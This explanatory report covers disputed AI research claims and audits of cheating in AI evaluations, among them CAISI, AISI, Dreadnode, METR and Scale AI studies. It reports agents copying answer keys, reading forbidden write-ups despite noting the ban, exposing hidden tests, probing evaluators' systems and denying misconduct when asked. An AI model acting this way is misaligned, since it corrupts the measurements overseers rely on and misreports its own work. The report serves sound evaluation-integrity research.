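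The evidence of independence is better for Problem 281. Here too, an AI system's announced solution turned out to have a predecessor, but the two proofs are different. The system was therefore not merely repeating the published proof, though it could have learned its own proof elsewhere.

Even a result with no known predecessor can draw heavily on earlier work. In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto, who also co-wrote the Gemini study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and it appears to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. Human mathematicians constantly adapt old arguments to new problems, so this doesn't make the result any less new, but it does affect what we can conclude about the model's inventiveness.

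Because these results differ so much in kind, a single total of "problems solved by AI" means very little. Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries by category. For each category it gives the number of distinct problems and the number of records, because several records can concern the same problem. It describes the wiki as an observational register. People choose which problems to attempt and which results to report, so the wiki's totals can't give a success rate. To calculate one, an evaluator also needs the failed attempts. Feng and colleagues reported theirs prominently, on Tao's advice.

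### The enzyme that two groups found

Mathematicians can settle most of these disputes by finding the earlier paper. A biology dispute in September 2026 was harder to settle because the earlier work was unpublished.

Anthropic said on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), about 950 Claude agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

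One agent noticed an unusual pattern in the raw DNA sequences and recognised that it resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, and searched the scientific literature. Anthropic named the system ART, and its scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

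Anthropic noted that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, but said that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" and said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

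Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the new finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. His objection appeared in a New York Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In a Spanish-language interview, elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he said Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He said his team had identified the same sequences in 2022 but had not published them, even as a preprint. He also denies that the system resembles CRISPR.

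Rodríguez Mestre says he has no proof that Claude drew on his work. He sees two possible explanations. Anthropic may have used his data, which he thinks is less likely, or its scientists may have already known about the sequences and steered Claude towards them with data they had prepared.

The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times story, reports Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Rodríguez Mestre says in the same summary that his group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Two groups that analyse the same public data can easily notice the same pattern without any contact, though he may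 think this too great a coincidence.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Rodríguez Mestre could have been first, and Anthropic could still be right that nobody had published a description. The remaining dispute is whether any of Rodríguez Mestre's work reached Anthropic's agents. An outsider would need Anthropic's training records, the agents' exact instructions and their starting data to settle it.

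An easier check would be to give the same task to another company's model that never had access to the Copenhagen files, and to block its access to the Anthropic preprint. If that model found the repeats, it would show that the public data is enough to find them, but it would not prove that Claude found them the same way.

If private drafts did reach the model, the repeats would still be in the DNA and the laboratory results would still be valid. Anthropic would have to give up only the claim that Claude made the discovery unaided, which is the part that resembles a test score.

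### New to whom?

A similar dispute arose in mathematics that month. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one day after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had posted related results obtained with AI agents. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had given its coding agent, Codex. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, recount both sides and decline to judge between them.

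Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a field or topic, along with access to papers and computing tools, and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months, and they don't claim that all of it is new. They also ask what counts as new when the agents can't access part of the literature.

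In practice, a "new" result is one for which no earlier version turned up in the literature that the searchers could reach. A little arithmetic shows how weak that can be. Let π be the chance that a solution was already in print before anyone searched, and let *s* be the chance that a search finds such a solution if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that one exists is

π(1 − *s*) / (1 − π*s*)

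In the Gemini study, nine of the 13 problems with meaningful answers already had solutions, so π can be taken as 9/13, or about 0.69. If a search finds 80% of existing solutions (an invented figure), there is still a 31% chance that one exists after a failed search. A second failed search would lower this to 8%, but only if the two searches tend to miss different papers, and often they won't. The answer to Problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled an Erdős problem, so any search for Erdős's name or question could miss it.

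Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that humans found even the remaining "new" results years ago but thought them too minor to publish. The same doubt applies to tests made from open problems, such as Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems.

### Citation, checking and modest claims

Scientists who use an existing result are expected to cite it, check it, and claim no more than they found. Weil broke the last of these norms. Aletheia fell short on the first two, and Feng and colleagues had to correct its work. Its solution to Problem 652 rests on a theorem about how often points and curves can meet, which it cited to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir. The team couldn't find that theorem, and it apparently doesn't exist. They found a similar one with different exponents in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians, and corrected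 the proof to match. The logic of the proof still held.

These norms don't fully explain why a literature find is respectable and a copied answer key isn't, although a researcher names the source and a cheat usually hides it. Suppose the BrowseComp agent that found "Chikwe" in a dataset record had followed all three norms. It would have submitted the name, said that it copied the name from a field labelled as the gold answer, and claimed no credit for searching. No one could fault its conduct, but the tester would still have no evidence that the agent can track down an obscure fact, and the automatic grader would still mark the answer correct. Disclosure would help only by letting the tester find that item and discard it.

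Conversely, an agent in AuditBench could discover a model's hidden behaviour by making the model write the user's next message, and never mention the researchers who introduced this technique. That would be poor scholarship in a published paper, but the missing citation would not weaken the result as evidence that the agent can audit models.

So citation norms govern honesty and credit, but a test can be invalid even when everyone follows them. They work well in mathematics largely because mathematicians want answers. Bloom wanted to know whether his problems had solutions, and he could learn that from a reference. An evaluator already has the answer and wants to know whether the agent can work it out, so an agent that returns the recorded answer gives no evidence of that ability, even if it says where the answer came from.

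Checking looks more promising than disclosure because it takes real work, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent can find an answer. An agent could copy an answer and then confirm it from independent sources, which would show that it can verify answers, a useful but different skill. Confirming that a named person fits a set of clues is usually much easier than finding that person among everyone who ever lived.

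A literature find can also be the correct response to a test item. If the task is to establish what is known about Problem 333, an agent that locates Erdős's 1977 paper has done better than one that proves the result afresh without noticing the paper. If the task is to prove something, the same find invalidates the item. Feng and colleagues report literature finds, rediscoveries and new solutions separately, so readers can count whichever ones matter to them. This disclosure by the experimenters protects the meaning of a score in a way that disclosure by the agent can't.

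It still depends on someone knowing where each answer came from. A model can't cite a source if it can't detect that it is using it. Feng and colleagues believe that every author of a mathematics paper should be human, partly because only humans can take responsibility for correct attributions. In an evaluation, the tester has that responsibility and may have to search the literature after a correct answer as carefully as a journal would before publishing it.

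## What audits of evaluation logs count as lookup

A literature search can show that an answer was already in print, but not that the agent used it. To find out whether it did, an evaluator has to read the agent's log, which records everything the agent wrote, every tool it used and everything the tools returned. Logs can run to hundreds of messages, so auditors now have language models read them first. Audit results vary widely. For one popular benchmark, three audits in less than a year put the rate of cheating at 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%.

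Cybench is a benchmark of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string, called the flag, which the agent must find by exploiting a weakness in a program or working through a set of files. Entrants often publish write-ups of their solutions after a competition, and some of these include the flag. Cybench tests hacking rather than research, but its auditors also have to decide what counts as lookup.

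### Information that the real job would not offer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, reviewed logs it had collected for other purposes. It divides cheating into grader gaming and solution contamination. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by disabling the check that a bug triggers. CAISI defines solution contamination, which is close to what data miners call leakage, as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the realistic setting the test imitates.

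CAISI's example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old bugs in real software projects. An agent with internet access can read the fixes in later versions of the software, which a programmer who met the bug when it was new could not have done. This is the "no time machine" rule again, and whether it applies depends on whose job the test imitates. The maintainer of a software library has no later version to consult, but someone using an old copy of the library should check whether a newer one fixes the problem.

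The realistic setting can also make lookup legitimate. During the cryptography puzzles, some agents consulted FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their known factors. Factoring a large number can be the hardest step in breaking a code, so an agent may get a large part of the solution from the database. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* still lists this as legitimate, along with reading documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages.

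CAISI ignores whether the agent broke a stated rule or knew better. It explains in its *Background* that an unintended solution threatens external validity, meaning whether a result holds outside the test. CAISI's instructions for Cybench had never told agents not to look up flags, so the lookups it found might not have counted under a definition based on written rules.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models reviewed each log using the intended solution and a list of the tricks known for that benchmark. Each gave a score from 1 to 10 for its confidence that the agent had cheated, and could separately flag cheating that led directly to a successful solution. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every success.

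*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports very few cases of answer lookup. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three puzzles by finding the answer online and its predecessor o3 solved one, while nine other models solved none this way. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read and used a newer version of the code in two of 2,490 runs by five models. These cases made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, and the paper describes both figures as lower bounds.

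Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 opened later changes to a project's code, though never the fix for the bug it was working on. The 0.3% and 0.1% figures exclude all of this because they count only successes.

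### Actions outside the rules

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets tasks in which models search for hidden flags, and each task has a defined scope and a set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and the model takes it to reach its goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit.

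AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. A language model monitored the logs for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an average of 11.0%. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

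Only part of that 11% is answer lookup, which here means searching for published solutions or trying to make the evaluation software leak the answer. The rest includes attacks on machines unrelated to the task and some guessing. The most alarming run in the audit involved a task that AISI had misconfigured, making it unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. CAISI's count of successful solutions would exclude that run because the model didn't solve the task.

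AISI reviews logs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. The 11% therefore does not mean that its published scores are too high. The rates describe how models behave, which a definition based on scope and rules is suited to measuring.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit it, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was little more help. Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of the cheating cases, according to The Decoder, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action. If auditors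 had to establish what a model knew before declaring a score invalid, they would have to leave many cases undecided, which is a good practical argument for CAISI's approach.

### Searches with an evident purpose

The highest figure comes from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles. Each model tried each puzzle under three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 logs. The agents had up to 30 minutes per puzzle, a command line, and dedicated tools for searching the web and reading pages.

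Dreadnode judges a search by its evident purpose. An agent may search for a method of attack by name or read a programming manual. Searching for the name of the puzzle or competition together with a word such as "solution" counts as cheating, even if the search returns nothing. If an innocent search turns up a write-up, the agent cheats only if it opens the page. An agent also cheats if it reads the flag from a file on its own machine, but tricking the target program into revealing the flag counts as solving the puzzle.

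Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 22 models being evaluated, applied these rules to each log. A simple program then searched for suspicious words and commands that the model had overlooked. The model reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues did not independently test the model's accuracy beforehand, but they read several hundred logs to find its mistakes.

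One of Dreadnode's cases is close to the line between research and lookup. A puzzle called "diffecient" requires two different inputs that produce the same output from a particular scrambling function. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages trying to compute such a pair. It then searched for the puzzle by name, found a write-up, and noted that its instructions forbade reading it. About 80 messages later it read one anyway and copied a pair that the cryptographers Aumasson and Bernstein had published. If the agent had found the same pair in the cryptographers' own work, by searching for the function rather than the puzzle, Dreadnode's rules would probably have treated this as technique research. The agent would then have had to recognise for itself that the pair solved the puzzle, which the write-up's author had already done.

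With no instruction against cheating, the agents solved 210 puzzles in 506 runs, and 78 of those successes (37.1%) involved cheating. The agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of all runs, including failed ones. All but one of the 22 models tried at least once, nearly always through the web.

But the agents broke no stated rule. The baseline instructions let them use every tool they had, including web search. The 78 successes are poor evidence of hacking skill, so CAISI's definition fits them well. It is much less clear whether they amount to misconduct, though the paper's title assumes they do.

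Other auditors are more reluctant to count a search alone as lookup. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats search hits and automatic flags only as leads and requires a person to confirm each against the original source. This policy is better for claims about a score, because a search that finds nothing can't have raised it. Dreadnode's policy is better for measuring how often agents try to look up answers.

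### From 37.1% to 0.3%

An audit called Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, falls between the two. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench logs (3.4%), involving four models. It counted agents that had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests. Kouremetis and colleagues say that Meerkat required a confirmed download of a write-up, whereas they count the search itself.

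Dreadnode's 37.1% is about 120 times CAISI's 0.3%. Part of the gap arises because CAISI divides by all logs and Dreadnode only by successful ones. Dreadnode's results by puzzle allow a rough estimate of how much the other differences contribute.

| What is counted | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnode's successes with any sign of cheating, as a share of successes | 78 of 210 | 37.1% |
| The same successes, as a share of all runs | 78 of 506 | 15.4% |
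| Only the successes on three puzzles that agents almost never solved honestly | 20 of 506 | 4.0% |
| Those 20, if Dreadnode had also run the other 17 puzzles and found no cheating | 20 of 880 | 2.3% |
| CAISI's successes through lookup, as a share of all logs | – | 0.3% |

Changing the denominator accounts for a factor of 2.4. Because Dreadnode's definition is broad, the third row counts only the successes that almost certainly depended on lookup. These are the 20 baseline runs in which agents passed the puzzles "partial-tenacity", "robust-cbc" and "failproof". The agents cheated in all 20, and when Dreadnode told them not to cheat, they solved these puzzles honestly only once in 129 attempts. Some of the other 58 successes must also have depended on lookup, so the broad definition accounts for a factor of at most 3.9. The choice of puzzles accounts for a further factor of at most 1.7.

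That leaves a factor of seven or eight, which must come mostly from differences in the models and their tools, or from lookups that CAISI's reviewers missed. CAISI's logs came from models from 2025 and earlier, and its agents reached the internet through a command line, while Dreadnode's had dedicated search tools. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is the only model in both audits, and neither found it using the web to cheat on Cybench. But it rarely solved anything in Dreadnode's runs, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

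Two other explanations in the paper are weaker. Kouremetis and colleagues say that their rates are higher partly because they count failed attempts. That is true of the 33.0%, but the 37.1% is a share of successes only, as is Meerkat's 3.4%, and it is still about eleven times as high. They also suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may already suppress cheating. CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags, so this can't explain much of the difference from CAISI's results.

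The choice of tasks can matter far more than it does in this comparison. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found in 2025 that frontier models exploited loopholes in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and over 30% on its research engineering tasks. A single cheating rate for "AI agents" is therefore almost meaningless unless it specifies the tasks.

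### Telling agents not to look

Dreadnode's other two sets of instructions forbade lookup. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without reading the flag from files or searching the internet for a solution. The severe version warned that Dreadnode was monitoring the run, listed the forbidden actions, and threatened automatic failure for any of them, even if the flag was correct.

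Both versions of the prohibition reduced attempts to cheat, from 33.0% of runs at baseline to 18.6% under the milder version and 8.5% under the severe one. Successes that involved cheating fell from 78 to 30 and then 11. The standard figures leave out xAI's Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs almost immediately. Web lookups fell from 161 runs at baseline to 25 under the severe version. But the number of runs in which agents looked for the flag on their own machine rose from 15 to 29 under the milder version and was 20 under the severe one, where seven models did this that had never done it at baseline. In seven runs under the severe version, the agent mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then broke it.

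Each model tried each puzzle only once under each version, so the results for single models are noisy. Even among runs with no cheating, a model's result on a puzzle changed between versions 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four puzzles or fewer. In the company's shorter account of the study, Kouremetis (2026) nevertheless reports that the severe instructions backfired on four models, although this effect can't be distinguished from chance in the paper's results.

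The prompt test also helps reconcile Dreadnode's audit with that of AISI, whose tasks come with rules. Three models appear in both audits, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which each tried to cheat.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard rule | Dreadnode, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 | 21.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
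| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 4.3 |

For all three models, AISI's rate is lower than Dreadnode's rate with no rule and higher than Dreadnode's rate under the severe rule. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two audits seems to come from whether anyone had told the agents not to look up answers. However, the tasks also differ, and each Dreadnode percentage is based on 23 runs, so 4.3% is a single run.

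CAISI has since rewritten its own rules, which it found hard to word well. For a benchmark in which agents attack known software flaws, its old instructions banned looking up any further details of the flaw. Yet CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code and study it, as a human researcher would. The new rule permits the source code but forbids analyses of the flaw and ready-made attacks. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewing models. In addition, CAISI now runs coding tests offline and allows internet access in hacking tests only for installing software and visiting a list of approved sites.

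### Would the agent have succeeded anyway?

Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to publish a "solve rate", which counts only successes with no sign of cheating. At baseline, the agents passed 41.5% of the time but had a solve rate of 26.1%. They attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. They say cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only two of its ten successes were clean.

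The prompt test suggests that this is far too harsh. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8's clean successes rose from eight to 20, exceeding its baseline total of 19, which included successes by cheating. These agents had apparently looked up many answers that they could have worked out. A solve rate measured while agents are allowed to look up answers without penalty doesn't distinguish the puzzles an agent can't solve from those it didn't try to work out.

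Let *N* be the number of runs, *S* the clean successes, *C* the successes that involved lookup, and *r* the share of those *C* successes that the agent would have achieved without looking anything up. Its unaided success rate is then

unaided rate = (*S* + *rC*) / *N*

Counting every lookup as a failure assumes that *r* = 0, and counting every one as a success assumes that *r* = 1. An evaluator can also discard the affected runs and report *S* / (*N* − *C*), which assumes that *r* equals the success rate in the remaining runs. For Dreadnode's baseline, where *S* = 132, *C* = 78 and *N* = 506, the three methods give success rates of 26.1%, 41.5% and 30.8%.

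When Dreadnode forbade lookup, the agents solved 36.0% of puzzles cleanly under the standard instructions and 34.4% under the severe ones. The formula gives those rates if *r* is 0.64 and 0.54, respectively. These values probably overstate *r* somewhat, because some of the extra clean solutions may have come from runs in which the agent had previously cheated and still failed. But they imply that the real inflation is six or seven points, not 15.

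The value of *r* varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. It must be close to zero for "partial-tenacity" and the other two puzzles that agents almost never solved honestly. It was evidently high for a puzzle called "frog-waf". All six baseline successes on that puzzle involved cheating, but agents given the severe instructions also passed six times, five of them without cheating.

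A more direct test of whether lookup produced a success is to change the information the agent receives and see whether its score changes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) gives an agent a correct value in one run and a matched incorrect value in another. If only the correct value raises the score, the agent's success depended on the value it was given. Logs alone can't establish this, because an agent may read an answer and still derive it.

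### When searching is the task

Dreadnode's rule would be hard to apply to BrowseComp, where agents are supposed to search the web for answers. In Scale AI's study of search-time contamination, agents could find the answers to about 3% of questions in online records of the test itself. So an auditor of BrowseComp has to distinguish pages about a question's subject from pages about the test.

An agent can reach a page about the test in two ways. Ordinarily, somebody has posted BrowseComp questions with their answers, and a normal search for the subject brings up the page. The agent can also conclude that it is being tested, work out which test it is taking, and search for the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did this in early 2026, identifying BrowseComp and obtaining correct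 answers from the answer key.

An agent that comes across the answer by accident and one that searches for the answer key both spoil the item, but they require different precautions. Blocking a page deals with an accidental leak. An agent searching for the key may look for another copy, so the tester has to protect the key itself and watch for agents that start searching for the test instead of researching the question.

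Anthropic corrected its published scores on 6 March 2026, after a better detection system checked the logs. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists all the affected answers as "unintended solutions", without separating them by how the model reached them. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, the system flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic reran those questions with the leaked sources blocked, and the model still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

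In the formula's terms, *r* was 8/11, or about 0.73. Had Anthropic marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have dropped by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. In the single-agent version, the system found three more unintended solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating the questions. That lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, though the model may have been able to answer some of the three questions properly.

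Anthropic also reran 11 flagged questions for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five right, a lower share than the larger model. The difference could be chance with so few questions, but one would expect a weaker model to depend more on leaked answers.

The corrections are tiny because the model found unintended solutions to fewer than 1% of the questions. They may be larger for other tests or later models. Anthropic had already been blocking known sources and reviewing logs for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but its improved system still found three cases that the original had missed.

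### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon and could not settle on a number. The 50% time horizon, METR's main measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates it from a model's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths.

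METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. This covers both exploiting a flaw in the test environment, as CAISI's definition does, and breaking a rule, as AISI's does. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, which is clearly answer lookup. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests METR would use to score it.

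METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

The BrowseComp correction moved a score by a quarter of a point, while here the choice of scoring changes the result by a factor of more than 20. One reason is that estimating a long time horizon depends on results from the longest tasks, and discarding the affected attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones. Discarding also assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar tasks where it didn't. If models tend to cheat when they are stuck, as Qwen 3.6 Plus did after 145 messages of legitimate work,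 that assumption overstates their ability.

Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheats on a task can sometimes solve it without cheating, as both Anthropic's reruns and Dreadnode's prompt test indicate. METR did not report reruns with the loopholes closed, so the size of the underestimate is unknown. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

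## Experiments that remove sources from the agent's reach

Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran a few BrowseComp questions, which showed how often its model had needed those sources. Other researchers have removed sources on a larger scale by blocking websites or limiting searches by date.

If an agent scores lower without a source, that doesn't prove the source was illegitimate, since a medical agent would also do worse without its textbooks. To find out whether an agent's answers came from the test itself, the evaluator has to remove material that came from the test and nothing else, which is difficult.

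### Blocking Hugging Face

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) says contamination occurs when a search returns clues about an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". This definition depends on where the material came from, so an agent may use a chemistry textbook that contains the answer, but not a copy of the test question with its recorded answer.

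They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged an attempt as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. The table gives the percentage of attempts flagged.

| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
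| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

The detector is crude. For Humanity's Last Exam it looks for the letters "hle", so the code as printed would wrongly flag a Hugging Face page about athletes. It also misses copies on every other site. The rates also may not apply to other companies' agents. Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

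On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. But the flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence, because it compares results on the same questions with and without access to Hugging Face. They had also selected the questions by what the agent retrieved, regardless of whether it answered correctly, so the drop didn't come from selecting questions it had got right by luck.

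The 15% probably means percentage points. If so, contamination of 3.4% of questions added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues note that differences of about a point can change the ranking of leading models on that test.

The GPQA results show why the rerun was necessary. Agents did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, on questions where they had retrieved a copy of GPQA than on the others. But when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on these flagged questions dropped, which suggests the copies had helped. The flagged questions were probably harder than average, perhaps because an agent searches longer when it is stuck and so comes across more copies. Overall GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, even with no web access, so these models evidently need little help from the web on that test.

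Search made a much larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The rest came from other websites, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it was due to research and how much to unblocked copies of the test.

### Stopping the web at a date

A date limit removes copies of a benchmark without requiring a list of the sites that host them, because no page from before the benchmark's release can be a copy of the published test. In another condition, Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which applies the "no time machine" requirement to the release date. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than usual but still well above scores without search.

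So later pages had helped, but they may not all have been copies. Han and colleagues assume that nobody needs information from after the release to answer the questions. Even if that is true, a new page can explain an old fact more clearly than earlier pages did.

The filter was also unreliable because it depended on the dates in each page's metadata, and many web pages have none. According to Perplexity, missing dates could make the results incomplete both before and after the cutoff date.

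In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They searched for pages from before each question opened, and a language model checked the results for later information. Google returned at least one page with a major clue from after the date limit for 71% of questions, and at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

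The pages got through in several ways. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2017 database that its owners had kept updating, and a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also give away an answer by what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which strongly suggested to a forecaster that there would be none by 2024.

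El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. They used 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. A model scored 0.244 with no search results, 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks or direct answers. On these questions, search improved the forecasts substantially only when the results contained leaks. Because the questions were a selected group, this doesn't show that search without leaks is useless for forecasting in general.

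These results make Scale AI's date-limited condition harder to interpret, although Perplexity's filter may work better or worse than Google's. If copies of the test got past the filter, the experiment understated their effect. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. This keeps the pages' content constant, but not necessarily their order in the search results. One existing system ranks its saved pages with a live Google search, so events after the date limit can affect which pages the agent sees first.

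### What happens when the answer appears

Blocking a whole site treats every page on it alike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the pages contained. They ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose logs are fully visible, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, and sorted what it found into three kinds of leakage:

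- Benchmark metadata: the search results include an address that suggests test material, whether or not the agent opens it.
- Question context: a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer: a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

The metadata category is very broad. Any address on the programming site GitHub counts, as does any address containing the word "quiz" or "test".

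The test for an explicit answer is much stricter. A language model compares each page with the question and the recorded answer, and reports contamination only if the page reproduces long stretches of the question word for word and explicitly pairs them with the correct answer. Everything else counts as "Legitimate Knowledge Retrieval", including a clinical guideline from which the agent can deduce the answer, a similar exam question about a patient of a different age, and even the exact question if the page doesn't answer it. In a check against human judgements on one benchmark, the model raised no false alarms but missed about one leak in six.

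Wang and colleagues' test differs from Scale AI's definition, given by Han and colleagues, in how it treats sources older than the benchmark. Many of the medical questions came from real exams and had been circulating on revision sites for years. A revision page that predates the benchmark isn't derived from it, so Han and colleagues' definition, read literally, would allow an agent to copy the answer from that page. Wang and colleagues' test would not. Their rule is better here, because the page contains the scored answer whichever came first.

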